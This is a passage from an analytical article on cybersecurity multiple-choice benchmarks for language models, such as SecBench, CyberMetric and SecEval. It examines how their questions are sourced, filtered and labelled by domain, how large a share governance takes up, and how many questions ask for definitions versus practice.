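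They did limit some of the longest sources. They took the 25 most common types of weakness and 175 random others from the Common Weakness Enumeration, and they also sampled the Windows documentation. A subject split into many small entries also had more chances to get questions, because GPT-4 wrote questions for each section of the Berkeley textbook but for each technique in ATT&CK.

### Questions that somebody had already written

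Jing and colleagues automatically extracted 10,551 multiple-choice questions for SecBench from existing material, including real exams and books. Exam questions are convenient because they already have answers and plausible wrong options, and reusing them also keeps the examiners' choice of topics. One of the tests in *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* consists of practice questions from CISSP study material. Its mix of topics is probably similar to the CISSP exam's, though practice questions need not follow the exam's official weights.

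The other 34,272 multiple-choice questions in SecBench came from the public contest. Experts sorted the entries into three quality levels, and higher levels earned more points. To reach the middle level, a question needed a clear domain, an unambiguous answer, an explanation and a checkable source. Jing and colleagues describe no extra reward for questions in domains that had few. Cloud security made up 4.8% of the multiple-choice questions, and basic hardware and software made up 2.1%. The researchers call the spread generally even and point out that 4.8% is still more than 2,000 questions.

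Contest rules like these may well favor subjects with official texts, because a writer can cite a clause of a regulation but may have no source to cite for what they learned by breaking into systems. This is a guess, since Jing and colleagues do not report how many entries were rejected in each domain. The contest's effect on language is better documented. The researchers say about 80% of the multiple-choice questions are in Chinese because the contest was held in Chinese.

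Websites where people share exam questions have their own bias. Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026), in *CyberCertBench*, collected questions from such sites for certificates in Cisco networking, Fortinet security products and the security of industrial systems. They warn that users tend to post questions they found difficult, surprising or likely to come up in the exam, and that their set has too few scenarios and practical configuration tasks. This shortage is partly because they dropped drag-and-drop questions and questions that depended on images. A task such as putting configuration steps in order or reading a network diagram is therefore more likely to be excluded than a question about a term.

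Yu and colleagues combined several of these methods. They assigned each area to people who knew it and drew on university exams, course materials, research papers and industry practice. They adapted existing exam questions by hand and used GPT-4 to turn ordinary text into new ones. To stop models from memorizing the answers, they also have a language model regularly rewrite questions or combine the ideas behind several old questions into a new one. These updates change the wording but probably preserve the original mix of topics, because the model works from questions already in the set.

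### What the filters remove

Filtering removed too few questions from CSEBenchmark to have caused the skew. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 11,743 questions. A program removed 275 that were too similar to earlier ones, and human reviewers removed another 418, nearly all because they had little to do with the intended knowledge point. Even if all 693 removed questions had been about the cloud, the cloud subdomain would have started with only 912, far fewer than web or programming.

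Tihanyi and colleagues removed 1,000 of CyberMetric's 11,000 questions, including ones that had nothing to do with security, referred to a missing table or had more than one right answer. They also found outdated answers, since some sources were up to ten years old. One question asked for the most widely used web server, which had changed since the source was published. Such filtering probably removes more questions on fast-moving subjects than on stable ones, but they do not break down the removals by domain.

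SecEval used GPT-4 to discard questions that were too simple or made no sense without the source. It then gave the model each remaining question with its source text, and dropped the question if the model's answer differed from the original. This catches mistakes, but it also removes questions whose answers a careful reader could reasonably dispute, which are common in practical security.

Filtering by difficulty can change the mix much more. Keppler and colleagues made a harder version of their set by removing every question that at least two of three small models answered correctly:

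| Questions on | Original | Harder version | Removed | Share of original | Share of harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco networking | 200 | 91 | 54.5% | 45.8% | 41.4% |
| Fortinet products | 141 | 86 | 39.0% | 32.3% | 39.1% |
| ISA/IEC 62443, an industrial security standard | 53 | 29 | 45.3% | 12.1% | 13.2% |
| General industrial security | 43 | 14 | 67.4% | 9.8% | 6.4% |

The shares are percentages of all four groups combined. Removing easy questions raised Fortinet's share by almost 7 percentage points with no new questions added, because small models did worse on questions about the company's products than on questions about general industrial security. Other benchmarks' coverage can change in the same way when easy questions are removed to keep them challenging.

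### Why rules become questions more easily than exploits

Standards are convenient partly because many are free to read. SecEval's makers chose textbooks with open licenses, and Tihanyi and colleagues took steps to keep non-public material out of their questions. Keppler and colleagues, by contrast, got their questions about ISA/IEC 62443 from exam-sharing sites, and they share the full text only with qualified researchers who request it. They suggest that models do badly on this standard because the web contains relatively little text from formal standards.

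Standards are also written in a style that is easy to turn into questions. A German government guideline on encryption requires a certain prime number to be at least 3,000 bits long, so a question writer only has to hide the number. Yu and colleagues published four English prompts for turning text into questions. Three instruct the model to leave one key part blank and offer wrong options that resemble the right one. Definitions and numerical limits suit this method well. An account of an attack is harder to reduce to one missing phrase because each step depends on the one before.

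A standard can also settle what counts as correct. One CyberMetric question asks for a recommended way to create a strong password "according to NIST guidelines". Experts might disagree about passwords, but they can look up what NIST recommends. Many standards and study guides also contain lists that question writers can use for the wrong options. In SecBench's question about shutting down a file-transfer service, the options are the four usual ways of treating a risk, so the writer didn't have to invent any.

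The answer to a question about how to gain administrator rights on a Linux server depends on the software version, the settings and what access the intruder already has, and several methods may work. A writer can add details until only one does, but then has to be sure that the other three options would fail, which may require testing them. Yu and colleagues report that many security tasks also need a suitable environment, such as a virtual machine in which to reproduce a vulnerability, which CS-Eval's static questions don't provide. They also name kernel exploitation, or attacks on the core of an operating system, as an area still to be added. Makers may also leave out attack methods deliberately, and the CS-Eval repository states that its content does not teach malicious attacks.

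Exploitation may get fewer questions because it is harder to write about, but this explanation is an inference, since none of these makers compared how hard it is to write questions on different subjects. Public text about attacks is also not scarce in general. For their 30,000-question set, RedSage-Bench, Suryanto and colleagues collected 4,032 documents on offensive skills, including penetration test reports, hacking tutorials and examples of attack code. These contain 37.8 million tokens, more than the 26.9 million in their documents on general knowledge and security frameworks.

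The researchers also kept the amount of text on each topic from determining its share of the questions. Software tools made up 57% of their source text, offensive skills 25%, and general knowledge and frameworks 18%. After removing weak questions, they sampled the rest by quota so that knowledge, skills and tools each got a third of the set. This gave offensive skills a larger share than text length would have, but the questions were not practical exercises. The instructions called for questions on stable facts and procedures that a model could answer without looking anything up, and Berriche and colleagues classify nearly all of the set as tests of knowledge rather than analysis.

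## How questions are assigned to domains

To measure a question set's mix of topics, someone has to decide which domain each question belongs to. Doing this by hand takes a long time for thousands of questions, so SecBench and a team at IBM used language models. The method determines whether a question can count in several domains and what happens to questions that fit none.

### Looking up phrases in CyBOK by hand

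The CyBOK team has published a manual method for course outlines and study guides. Nautiyal and Rashid describe four steps:

1. List the key words and phrases in the material.
2. Look each one up in CyBOK's mapping reference, an index from concepts to knowledge areas.
3. Find the matching topic in that area's knowledge tree, a diagram of its topics and subtopics, and read the chapter itself if necessary.
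4. If the index has no suitable entry, pick the likeliest area from short descriptions of them all, then check its tree and chapter.

A topic can match CyBOK even if the wording differs. Rashid and colleagues call a match "specific" if CyBOK has the same item and "conceptual" if it covers only the underlying idea. For example, they matched a heading on baseline security in the CISSP book to CyBOK's material on risk assessment methods.

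Some phrases don't fit anywhere in CyBOK. They may be outside its scope, relevant to security but missing from it, or too broad for any one place. Each domain's share depends on whether the total includes questions that fit nowhere. If 20 of 100 questions are about governance and 10 fit nowhere, governance has 20% of all the questions but 22% of those that fit.

Even when a phrase does fit, there may be several acceptable places for it. Aung and Togbe (2026), in *CyBOKClaw*, tested a program that suggests five places in CyBOK for each phrase from a syllabus. They compared its suggestions with places that people had already chosen:

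| Phrases from | Exact place among the five | At least one place an expert would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Eight datasets used to develop the program | 64.73% | 91.88% |
| Three further datasets | 81.19% | 98.00% |

An exact match is a demanding standard because it requires the same knowledge area, topic and subtopic. Choosing only among broad areas is easier, and the two people who did so for Hallett and colleagues agreed well. Aung and Togbe attribute much of the difficulty to vague phrases, such as the lecture title "Security Overview". Exam questions are usually more specific, but they contain many phrases that have little to do with the answer.

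### One label per question

A program could label questions by searching for keywords, but many security terms also have ordinary meanings. Cisco's *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* describes using 795 keywords to search general training data for security content. Words such as "policy", "secure" and "sandbox" produced so many false matches that the researchers stopped counting 17 of the keywords towards a match. They also had to exclude non-English text because all the keywords were in English. In one dataset, the keywords matched 37,451 prompts, but a second check with a small language model reduced the estimate to 8,555.

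Jing and colleagues instead had GPT-4 read each SecBench question and choose the most relevant of nine domains:

- security management
- data security
- network and infrastructure security
- security standards and regulations
- application security
- identity and access control
- fundamental software and hardware
- endpoint and host security
- cloud security

The paper acknowledges that a question could reasonably belong to more than one domain. GPT-4 could also answer "Others", but the paper does not report how often it did, and the published breakdown covers only the nine domains.

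The instructions to GPT-4 included three labeled examples, one of which shows how unclear the boundaries between domains are. The question is what is directly related to database security, and the correct answer is the granularity of access control, meaning how finely an administrator can divide permissions. This question is labeled data security, although identity and access control would fit just as well. GPT-4 may have followed the example and put other questions about access to data in the same domain.

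Jing and colleagues checked the labels on a random "mini-batch" by hand and concluded that the model had labeled it successfully. They don't give the size of the batch or the number of mistakes. They call the labeling model GPT-4 in one place and GPT-4o in another.

Even a low error rate can badly distort the count for a small domain. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 questions are about the cloud, and that a model labels all 20 correctly but also labels 1% of the other 980 as cloud questions. About 30 questions would then have the cloud label, a third of them wrongly, and the cloud's share would appear to be 3% instead of 2%, even though about 99% of all the labels were right.

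### Several labels per question

IBM's *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, which presents the CyberPal 2.0 models, allows a question to have several labels. The researchers argue that real problems span several domains. A phishing campaign, for example, can involve human behavior, stolen logins and incident response.

IBM researchers labeled the questions in nine tests, including SecEval, CTIBench-MCQ and the 2,000-question CyberMetric, using OpenAI's freely downloadable model gpt-oss-120b. For each of ten categories, the model had to write a brief explanation and then answer yes or no on whether the question belonged. In SecBench, GPT-4 had to give the label before its reasons. IBM's order is probably better, because a model writes its answer from beginning to end, so an explanation can influence the label only if it comes first.

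IBM adapted its categories from the Cisco report:

| Category | Examples of content |
|---|---|
| Governance, risk and compliance | Risk management, regulations, security frameworks, policies |
| Network, infrastructure and endpoint security | Firewalls, mobile devices, industrial systems |
| Application and software security | Secure development, vulnerability management, penetration testing |
| Cloud and data security | Cloud tools, access management, data loss prevention, cloud compliance |
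| Identity, access and zero trust | Logins, permissions, privileged accounts |
| Security operations and monitoring | Log analysis, automation, rules for detecting attacks |
| Threat intelligence and incident response | Threat hunting, malware techniques, forensics |
| Cryptography and secure communications | Algorithms, key management, secure protocols |
| Security awareness and human risk | Phishing, insider threats, staff training |
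| Cisco: emerging technologies and future threats; IBM: other | Cisco: AI security, deepfakes, quantum threats; IBM: anything not covered above |

The IBM paper describes its list as a combination of Cisco's categories and SecEval's, but the first nine categories have the same subtopics as Cisco's. The printed instructions also require a yes or no for "FutureSec", which is not one of IBM's ten categories and seems to be left over from Cisco's tenth category. The published counts have no column for FutureSec, so it is unclear what happened to any questions the model assigned to it.

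The number of labels a question gets depends partly on how readily a model answers yes. IBM's instructions include a question about a measure that blocks applications from running unless they come from legitimate repositories. The question is clearly about protecting endpoints, such as laptops, but a generous labeler might also say yes to application security.

IBM's counts average about 2.1 labels per SecEval question and 1.5 per CyberMetric question. A domain that appeared in 30% of the questions in each set would have about 14% of SecEval's labels but 20% of CyberMetric's. Comparing shares of labels would make SecEval look weaker in that domain, even though the shares of questions were equal.

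### What IBM's check against SecEval can show

The IBM researchers tested their method by comparing its results with SecEval's nine topics. Agreement ranged from 83.7% for application security to 100% for cryptography.

These figures are hard to interpret because the labels used for comparison also came from a model, which IBM says was OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o came out in 2024, the year after SecEval, so either the IBM team relabeled the questions or it named the wrong model. Two models from the same company may well share mistakes. For example, if both labeled every question that mentions a policy as governance, they would agree on all of those questions but be wrong about many of them.

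SecEval also has no topic for governance, cloud security, identity or human behavior. Even perfect agreement with SecEval's topics would therefore not show that IBM's model can recognize a governance question. This is a serious gap for anyone using the model's labels to measure how many questions in a set are about governance.

The paper doesn't define agreement either. IBM may have counted a match whenever the expected category was among a question's labels. Under that rule, a model that gave every question every label would score 100%. SecEval lists only 14 cryptography questions, but IBM's model gave a cryptography label to 569 SecEval questions. Many of the extra labels may be correct, because questions about websites and operating systems often involve encryption, but agreement on the original 14 would not show whether they are.

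IBM's agreement figure for memory safety is 99.9%, but SecEval lists only 48 questions on that topic, and a single disagreement would lower the figure to 97.9%. This suggests that IBM calculated agreement in some other way or used different labels.

A stronger check would compare the model's labels with human ones. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) had people review 200 labels from a model, and the reviewers found 92.0% correct. Two human annotators reached a kappa of 0.70, and a second model chose the same cell of the classification table 80.5% of the time.

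### Two questions under three frameworks

Two questions published with SecBench show how much a question's domain can depend on the framework. The placements below are judgments based on each framework's descriptions, and another labeler might choose differently.

One SecBench question is about shutting down a vulnerable file-transfer (FTP) service after a risk assessment. The answer is risk avoidance, and SecBench assigns the question to security management.

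Under the CyBOK method, a labeler might list "risk assessment", "risk treatment", "vulnerabilities" and "FTP service". The first two lead to Risk Management & Governance, which has a branch on methods of assessing and managing risk. "FTP service" fits Network Security better. But the question doesn't require knowledge of FTP, since the answer would be the same if the organization had shut down a different service. A labeler who considers what someone must know to answer it would choose Risk Management & Governance alone. By the same reasoning, the CISSP domain is Security and Risk Management.

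NICE is harder to apply because its main categories group jobs. Deciding what to do about a risk fits Oversight and Governance, finding the vulnerabilities fits Protection and Defense, and shutting down the service fits Implementation and Operation. Oversight and Governance best matches what the question tests, but a labeler who focused on the work described could defend any of the three.

The second question is about two-key triple DES, an old way of strengthening the DES cipher by applying it three times. With plaintext P, ciphertext C and two different keys, K1 and K2, the formula is

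C = E<sub>K1</sub>(D<sub>K2</sub>(E<sub>K1</sub>(P))),

where E means encrypt and D means decrypt. The question asks for the effective key length and offers 56, 128, 168 and 112 bits. A DES key has 56 effective bits, and the third step reuses the first key, so the answer is 2 × 56 = 112.

SecBench has no cryptography domain, and its example puts this question under data security. CISSP covers cryptography in Security Architecture and Engineering. NICE has a competency area for cryptography, separate from its five job categories. Of those categories, Design and Development is probably the closest, since designers choose which ciphers a system uses.

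In CyBOK, the question fits Cryptography, which belongs to the broad category Systems Security, but it could also fit Applied Cryptography, which belongs to Infrastructure Security. Version 1.1 added Applied Cryptography, so a researcher using the original CyBOK would not have had to choose.

| Scheme | Shutting down FTP | Triple DES key length |
|---|---|---|
| SecBench's own label | Security management | Data security |
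| CISSP | Security and Risk Management | Security Architecture and Engineering |
| NICE | Oversight and Governance | Cryptography competency area, or Design and Development |
| CyBOK | Risk Management & Governance | Cryptography, or Applied Cryptography |

The frameworks largely agree that the first question is about governance. They disagree much more about the second, even though its subject is obvious. This makes it risky to convert published counts from one scheme to another by matching domain names. For example, SecBench's data security sounds like CISSP's Asset Security, which covers classifying, keeping and destroying data. Matching them would put the triple DES question in Asset Security, although CISSP covers ciphers in another domain. A reliable conversion requires relabeling the questions.

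### What the category boundaries hide

The Cisco report and the IBM paper have no separate category for offensive topics. Both put penetration testing under application and software security, on the same line as vulnerability management, and malware techniques under threat intelligence and incident response. Neither list mentions reverse engineering or writing exploits.

If one set had 30 questions about reviewing code and managing updates, and another had 30 about breaking into a web application, both would appear in the table as 30 application security questions, although only the second set tests knowledge of attacks. SecEval has a separate topic for penetration testing, so relabeling its questions with IBM's categories loses that distinction.

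A question on how malware exploits a faulty program and a question on how to detect that malware could both be labeled application security and threat intelligence, so allowing several labels per question does not reliably separate attack from detection. SecBench's nine domains have the same weakness because they separate attacks mainly by target, such as an application, a network or a computer.

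Other boundaries can make a topic look better covered than it is. Cisco and IBM list access management under both cloud and identity. A question about managing employees' permissions could therefore receive a cloud label even if the company used no cloud services. Encryption appears under both cloud and cryptography, and compliance under both cloud and governance. A high count for cloud and data security may include few questions that require knowledge of cloud services.

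The main text of Cisco's report lists cloud security among the topics that existing tests underrepresent, but a figure caption lists it among those they overrepresent. The report gives no target mix of topics for either judgment, so readers cannot tell which is right.

Researchers could give each question a second label for whether it tests knowledge of attacking, defending or neither. They could then keep the ten categories and still see how many application security questions are about attacks.

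## How much of each question set is governance and compliance

Governance, risk and compliance (GRC) makes up a large share of some question sets, but not all. It is the largest category in CyberMetric, where it comes up in 36% of the questions. It ranks second in SecEval, behind application security, and fifth in CTIBench-MCQ.

### IBM's counts

These rankings come from IBM's *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, for which a language model gave each question every category label that applied. The table shows the number of labels in three of the main sets and in a set of practice questions from CISSP study material:

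| Category | CyberMetric (2,000 questions) | SecEval | CTIBench-MCQ | CISSP practice questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance, risk and compliance | 722 | 706 | 404 | 102 |
| Network, infrastructure and endpoint | 563 | 620 | 516 | 42 |
| Application and software | 250 | 1,099 | 935 | 16 |
| Cloud and data | 37 | 117 | 90 | 0 |
| Identity, access and zero trust | 253 | 499 | 315 | 26 |
| Security operations and monitoring | 182 | 300 | 422 | 20 |
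| Threat intelligence and incident response | 304 | 370 | 1,409 | 30 |
| Cryptography | 373 | 569 | 112 | 20 |
| Awareness and human risk | 172 | 98 | 64 | 18 |
| Other | 119 | 18 | 11 | 22 |
| All labels | 2,975 | 4,396 | 4,278 | 296 |

In CyberMetric, GRC has 28% more labels than the next category, network security. In the CISSP questions it has more than twice as many. CTIBench-MCQ is about threat intelligence, and that category leads with 1,409 of the 2,500 questions.

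Even so, 404 CTIBench-MCQ questions are labeled GRC, and many of those labels are probably correct. Cisco's *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* lists NIST publications and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, among the set's sources.

IBM counted only the 2,000-question version of CyberMetric, so the proportions may be different in the full set of 10,000.

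### Share of questions and share of labels

GRC makes up either 36% or 24% of CyberMetric, depending on the denominator:

- 722 ÷ 2,000 questions = 36%
- 722 ÷ 2,975 labels = 24%

The shares of questions for CyberMetric's ten categories add up to 149%. The shares of labels add up to 100%, but they give more weight to questions that cover several subjects. A question about a stolen password, a hacked network and the resulting investigation might add three labels to the total, compared with one for a question purely about risk policy.

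| Question set | GRC's share of questions | GRC's share of labels | Labels per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISSP practice questions | 52% | 34% | 1.5 |
| CyberMetric (2,000) | 36% | 24% | 1.5 |
| SecEval | 33% | 16% | 2.1 |
| CTIBench-MCQ | 16% | 9% | 1.7 |

The question sets rank in the same order by questions and by labels, but the gaps between them differ. CyberMetric is 3 percentage points ahead of SecEval by questions and 8 points ahead by labels, because SecEval's questions have more labels each.

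IBM doesn't say how many CISSP questions there were, but the models' scores on them include 83.33%, 86.36% and 88.89%. These are 5/6, 19/22 and 8/9, so the number of questions must be a multiple of 198. There were only 296 labels, so if every question received at least one, there were 198 questions. For SecEval, the table uses the advertised total of 2,126 questions. Berriche and colleagues found 2,189 in the released file, which would lower GRC's share of questions to 32%.

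Neither share shows how many questions are only about governance. CyberMetric has 975 more labels than questions, so all 722 of its GRC questions could also have a technical label.

### Could the labels be wrong?

SecEval's 706 GRC labels are surprising because the set has no governance topic and draws mostly on textbooks, developers' manuals and catalogues of weaknesses and attacks. IBM's GRC category includes "Security Policies & Architecture", so the model may have counted technical questions as GRC, such as those about the password policy on a Windows computer. IBM reports no human check of the GRC labels.

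CTIBench-MCQ can provide a rough limit on the problem. Suppose all 404 of its GRC labels were mistakes. The model would then have wrongly given the label to 16% of questions that had nothing to do with governance. Suppose it also made mistakes at this rate on the other sets but never missed a real governance question. If the true share of governance questions in a set were *t*, the share with a GRC label would be

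*t* + 0.16 × (1 − *t*).

For CyberMetric this has to equal 0.36, which makes *t* about 24%. The same calculation gives about 20% for SecEval and 42% for the CISSP questions. The error rate may vary, since a Windows manual probably mentions policies more often than a threat report does. But even with this many mistakes, governance would be a substantial part of CyberMetric.

CyberMetric's sources also make a high figure plausible, because its largest group of questions covers NIST guidelines and the documents that define internet protocols. But a NIST guideline can be about ciphers, and a labeling model might classify a question as compliance just because it mentions NIST. SecEval's figure is the least certain of the four, because neither its topics nor its sources suggest that a third of its questions should be about governance.

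### Why Cisco found too much application security

Cisco's researchers also sorted the questions in common security tests and concluded that application security was heavily overrepresented. The report gives the results only as a chart without percentages, and the chart's caption contradicts the report's text on cloud security.

The finding on application security is compatible with IBM's counts, because both companies looked at more than general knowledge questions. Cisco says the excess was greatest in the CTIBench tasks. In one of these, CTIBench-RCM, a model matches a vulnerability report to the type of software flaw that caused the vulnerability. IBM counted 1,995 application security labels and 87 GRC labels in this task.

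Across all nine of IBM's tests, application security has 29% of the labels, threat intelligence and incident response has 20%, and GRC has 13%. Without CTIBench-RCM, application security falls to 22% and GRC rises to just under 15%. Pooled security tests therefore tend to contain a lot of application security, while CyberMetric alone contains a lot of governance.

IBM and Cisco also judge the mix differently. The IBM paper says its tests align closely with organizations' security priorities and focus on threat intelligence, incident response, security operations, application security and identity management. That list omits governance, risk and compliance (GRC), which has 2,537 labels across the nine tests, more than security operations (1,531) or identity (1,519). The paper cites no survey of organizations' priorities.

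Cisco sorted the security-related prompts in eight public datasets used to train chat models and found that they covered the categories more evenly than the tests did. This comparison doesn't show how much of a test each category should take up, because an even spread isn't necessarily the right target and Cisco's chart of these prompts has no percentages.

### SecBench

Two of SecBench's nine domains, "security management" and "security standards and regulations", cover governance. Jing and colleagues describe the multiple-choice questions as generally evenly spread across the nine domains. In the text, they give shares only for the three smallest, which together have 12.4% of the questions.

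The other shares can be estimated from the published test results. A model's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracies in the nine domains, weighted by how many questions each domain has:

overall accuracy = *w*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>9</sub>*a*<sub>9</sub>,

where *a* is the accuracy in a domain and *w* is the domain's share of the questions. Jing and colleagues report the overall accuracy and all nine domain accuracies for each model, so every model provides one equation. Three of the shares are known and all nine must add up to 100%, so five models are enough to find the other six.

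This gives about 17% for security management and 14% for standards and regulations, or 31% together. Two different groups of five models gave totals within a percentage point of each other, so rounding in the published accuracies doesn't seem to matter much. The estimate assumes that the nine domains include every question.

SecBench divides governance into two domains, which together hold 31% of its questions. As a single domain, governance would be by far the largest, since application security, the largest technical domain, has only about 16%. The division is part of the reason the questions look evenly spread across subjects. Governance would have stood out more if SecBench had instead divided application security into web and mobile security.

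These shares describe the full collection of 44,823 multiple-choice questions. Berriche and colleagues found 661 English ones in the public release, or 1.5% of the full collection.

The 661 questions probably aren't a random sample of the whole collection, because the English questions seem to differ from the Chinese ones. GPT-4o answered 93% of the Chinese questions correctly but only 83% of the English ones, and Meta's Llama-3-8B scored 81% in Chinese and 65% in English. Llama models are trained mainly on English text, so the English questions are probably harder or cover different topics. With a random sample, the governance share of the whole collection would probably be within about 3.5 points of 31%, but here the error could be larger.

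The contest that supplied most of SecBench's questions was in Chinese, so a larger share of the English ones may come from professional exams and books. If so, the English release might have an even higher proportion of governance questions than the full collection. Nobody seems to have published its mix of topics, so a score on it is weak evidence of how a model would do on the full collection.

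### How far apart two sets are

Comparing the sets one category at a time doesn't show how different they are overall. A common measure for this is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares:

*D* = ½ × (|*p*<sub>1</sub> − *q*<sub>1</sub>| + |*p*<sub>2</sub> − *q*<sub>2</sub>| + … + |*p*<sub>n</sub> − *q*<sub>n</sub>|).

Here *p* and *q* are the shares of each category in the two sets. The sum is halved because it counts each shift between categories twice, once where a share rises and once where another falls. The result is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have no category in common.

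The same distance can measure how far a question set is from a target mix. The imaginary 100-question set from the first section has 40% governance and 2% cloud security. Its distance from the cloud team's target is half of 30 + 28 + 2 percentage points, or 0.30. Its distance from the audit team's target is only 0.08.

For real sets with several labels per question, the calculation needs shares of labels, because shares of questions don't add up to 100%. Here it is for CyberMetric and CTIBench-MCQ:

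| Category | CyberMetric | CTIBench-MCQ | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance, risk and compliance | 24.3% | 9.4% | +14.8 |
| Network, infrastructure and endpoint | 18.9% | 12.1% | +6.9 |
| Application and software | 8.4% | 21.9% | −13.5 |
| Cloud and data | 1.2% | 2.1% | −0.9 |
| Identity, access and zero trust | 8.5% | 7.4% | +1.1 |
| Security operations and monitoring | 6.1% | 9.9% | −3.7 |
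| Threat intelligence and incident response | 10.2% | 32.9% | −22.7 |
| Cryptography | 12.5% | 2.6% | +9.9 |
| Awareness and human risk | 5.8% | 1.5% | +4.3 |
| Other | 4.0% | 0.3% | +3.7 |

The absolute differences add up to about 82 percentage points, and the distance is half of that, 0.41. This means 41% of CyberMetric's labels would have to move to other categories to match CTIBench-MCQ. Governance accounts for less of the distance than threat intelligence, in which CTIBench-MCQ specializes.

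The same calculation for every pair gives:

| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| CyberMetric and CISSP practice questions | 0.15 |
| CyberMetric and SecEval | 0.22 |
| SecEval and CTIBench-MCQ | 0.28 |
| SecEval and CISSP practice questions | 0.31 |
| CyberMetric and CTIBench-MCQ | 0.41 |
| CTIBench-MCQ and CISSP practice questions | 0.44 |

CyberMetric differs from the CISSP questions by 0.15, which is less than it differs from either of the other two sets. Part of that difference may be chance, because the CISSP set is small. Two sets of that size drawn from the same pool of questions would usually differ by at least 0.06.

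The distance depends on how finely the categories divide the subject. If IBM had put network and application security in one category, CyberMetric's surplus in network security would have offset part of its deficit in application security, and its distance from CTIBench-MCQ would have been 0.34 instead of 0.41. Distances are therefore comparable only when they are calculated with the same categories and labeling method.

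### Is a third too much?

The CISSP exam, an obvious point of comparison, gives 16% of its weight to Security and Risk Management. CyberMetric's GRC share is 24% of labels or 36% of questions, which appears to be between one and a half and just over two times the exam's share. This comparison is rough because the exam's weights and IBM's labels define governance differently.

If the 198 CISSP practice questions followed the exam's weights, about 32 would belong to the Security and Risk Management domain, but IBM's model labeled 102 of them as governance, risk and compliance (GRC). Some of the extra labels probably went to questions on audits, data rules and business continuity, which the exam puts in other domains. The practice questions may also contain more governance than the exam does.

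When both sets are labeled the same way, 36% of CyberMetric questions are about governance, compared with 52% of the CISSP questions. This is a better comparison than the one with the official 16%, because any overuse of the GRC label affects both sets. CyberMetric therefore does not seem unusually heavy on governance for a broad professional exam, though such an exam may itself be a poor target for a language model.

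A comparison with NICE or CyBOK would help, but no one appears to have published a mapping of any of these question sets to either framework. The closest alternative is from Wang and colleagues, who manually matched the requirements of six jobs at Google, Amazon and Microsoft to their own 345 knowledge points. Two of the jobs were on red teams, which test defenses by attacking them, and three of the others were for engineers. None was primarily a governance job, although Amazon's privacy engineer role came closest.

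CyberMetric's share of governance and human risk labels looks ordinary for a security syllabus, based on a very rough comparison with CyBOK. IBM's GRC and human risk categories together account for 30% of CyberMetric's labels. CyBOK's human, organizational and regulatory category, which covers similar ground, makes up about a third of the CISSP reference book and of most of the curricula that Hallett and colleagues compared. The match isn't exact, since CyBOK also puts privacy in this category, while IBM puts it under cloud and data security.

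Those who defend a large governance share can also point out that governance is a large part of real security work. Job advertisements offer some support. CyberSeek (2025), a source of data on the US security job market from Lightcast and the trade association CompTIA, sorted postings into the five NICE categories:

| NICE category | Job postings | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight and Governance | 355,590 | 28% |
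| Implementation and Operation | 335,993 | 26% |
| Design and Development | 331,644 | 26% |
| Protection and Defense | 238,516 | 19% |
| Investigation | 19,525 | 2% |

Oversight and Governance is the largest category at 28%, slightly more than GRC's 24% of the labels in CyberMetric. A posting may count in more than one category, so the share of labels is probably the fairer comparison. But NICE's category is broader than IBM's, since it also includes managing training programs, and advertisements measure hiring rather than how people spend their time.

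Governance ranks lower in a survey of skills shortages by ISC2 (2025), which covered 16,029 security professionals. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Skills Shortages Trump Headcount as Critical Cyber Challenge*, 29% of respondents reported a shortage in risk assessment and 27% in GRC. AI came first with 41%, followed by cloud security with 36%. These figures measure scarcity, so a skill could be essential to most security jobs and still rank low because plenty of people have it.

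More recent job advertisements also favor technical work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* reports that security engineers and the analysts who monitor systems for attacks were the most sought-after workers in the G7 countries from April 2025 to March 2026. Some of them are taking on more oversight as AI handles routine alerts, for example by checking the AI's output, so their work may be moving toward governance even though their job titles remain technical.

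On this evidence, about a quarter to a third is a defensible share for governance in a general question set, and CyberMetric and SecBench are in or near that range. A set meant to test whether a model can help investigate an intrusion should have far less governance, and a set used to choose an assistant for auditors should have more.

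## How many questions ask for definitions rather than practice

A question set can have a sensible mix of topics and still test mostly definitions. One of the offensive skills questions in RedSage-Bench, the 30,000-question set from Suryanto and colleagues, is "What is the purpose of using the ORDER BY clause in SQL injection attacks?" SQL injection is an attack that slips database commands into a website's input. The question is about exploitation, but a model can answer it by remembering that the clause is for working out how many columns a query returns, without knowing how to carry out any part of the attack.

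Conversely, SecBench labels its governance question about shutting down a file-transfer service "logical reasoning", a category for questions whose answer has to be inferred from the information given.

### Asking about one topic in two ways

Public question sets contain both kinds of question on the same topic:

| Topic | Asks what something is | Asks how to do something |
|---|---|---|
| Network scanning | MMLU Computer Security: basic facts about Nmap, a scanning program | CyberMetric-80: the exact option, `-sS`, for one type of Nmap scan |
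| Password attacks | CSEBenchmark: how brute force differs from password spraying, which tries a few passwords on many accounts | CSEBenchmark: how to use John the Ripper, a password-cracking program |

The Nmap examples come from an analysis by Keppler and colleagues, who list the basic facts among MMLU's easy questions and the exact option among CyberMetric's hard ones.

The contrast between definitions and practice combines two distinctions that Bloom's revised taxonomy, a standard scheme for describing what students learn, keeps separate: the type of knowledge and what someone does with it. *AgentBnB* (2025), a paper on a security training game, lists types of knowledge that include factual, conceptual and procedural, and mental processes that include remembering, applying and evaluating. Any type can go with any process. In its instructions for writing questions, *AdEval* (2025) states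 that remembering can involve procedural knowledge as well as facts. For example, a question about Nmap's `-sS` option concerns a procedure, but a model can answer it from memory.

SecBench's labels describe the mental process and CSEBenchmark's describe the type of knowledge. Their percentages are therefore not measurements of the same thing.

### The counts in SecBench and CSEBenchmark

| Question set | Label | Questions | Share |
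|---|---|---|---|
| SecBench, multiple choice | Knowledge retention | about 40,700 | 90.8% |
| | Logical reasoning | about 4,120 | 9.2% |
| SecBench, short answer | Knowledge retention | about 1,130 | 36.6% |
| | Logical reasoning | about 1,960 | 63.4% |
| CSEBenchmark, multiple choice | Factual | 660 | 6.0% |
| | Conceptual | 2,386 | 21.6% |
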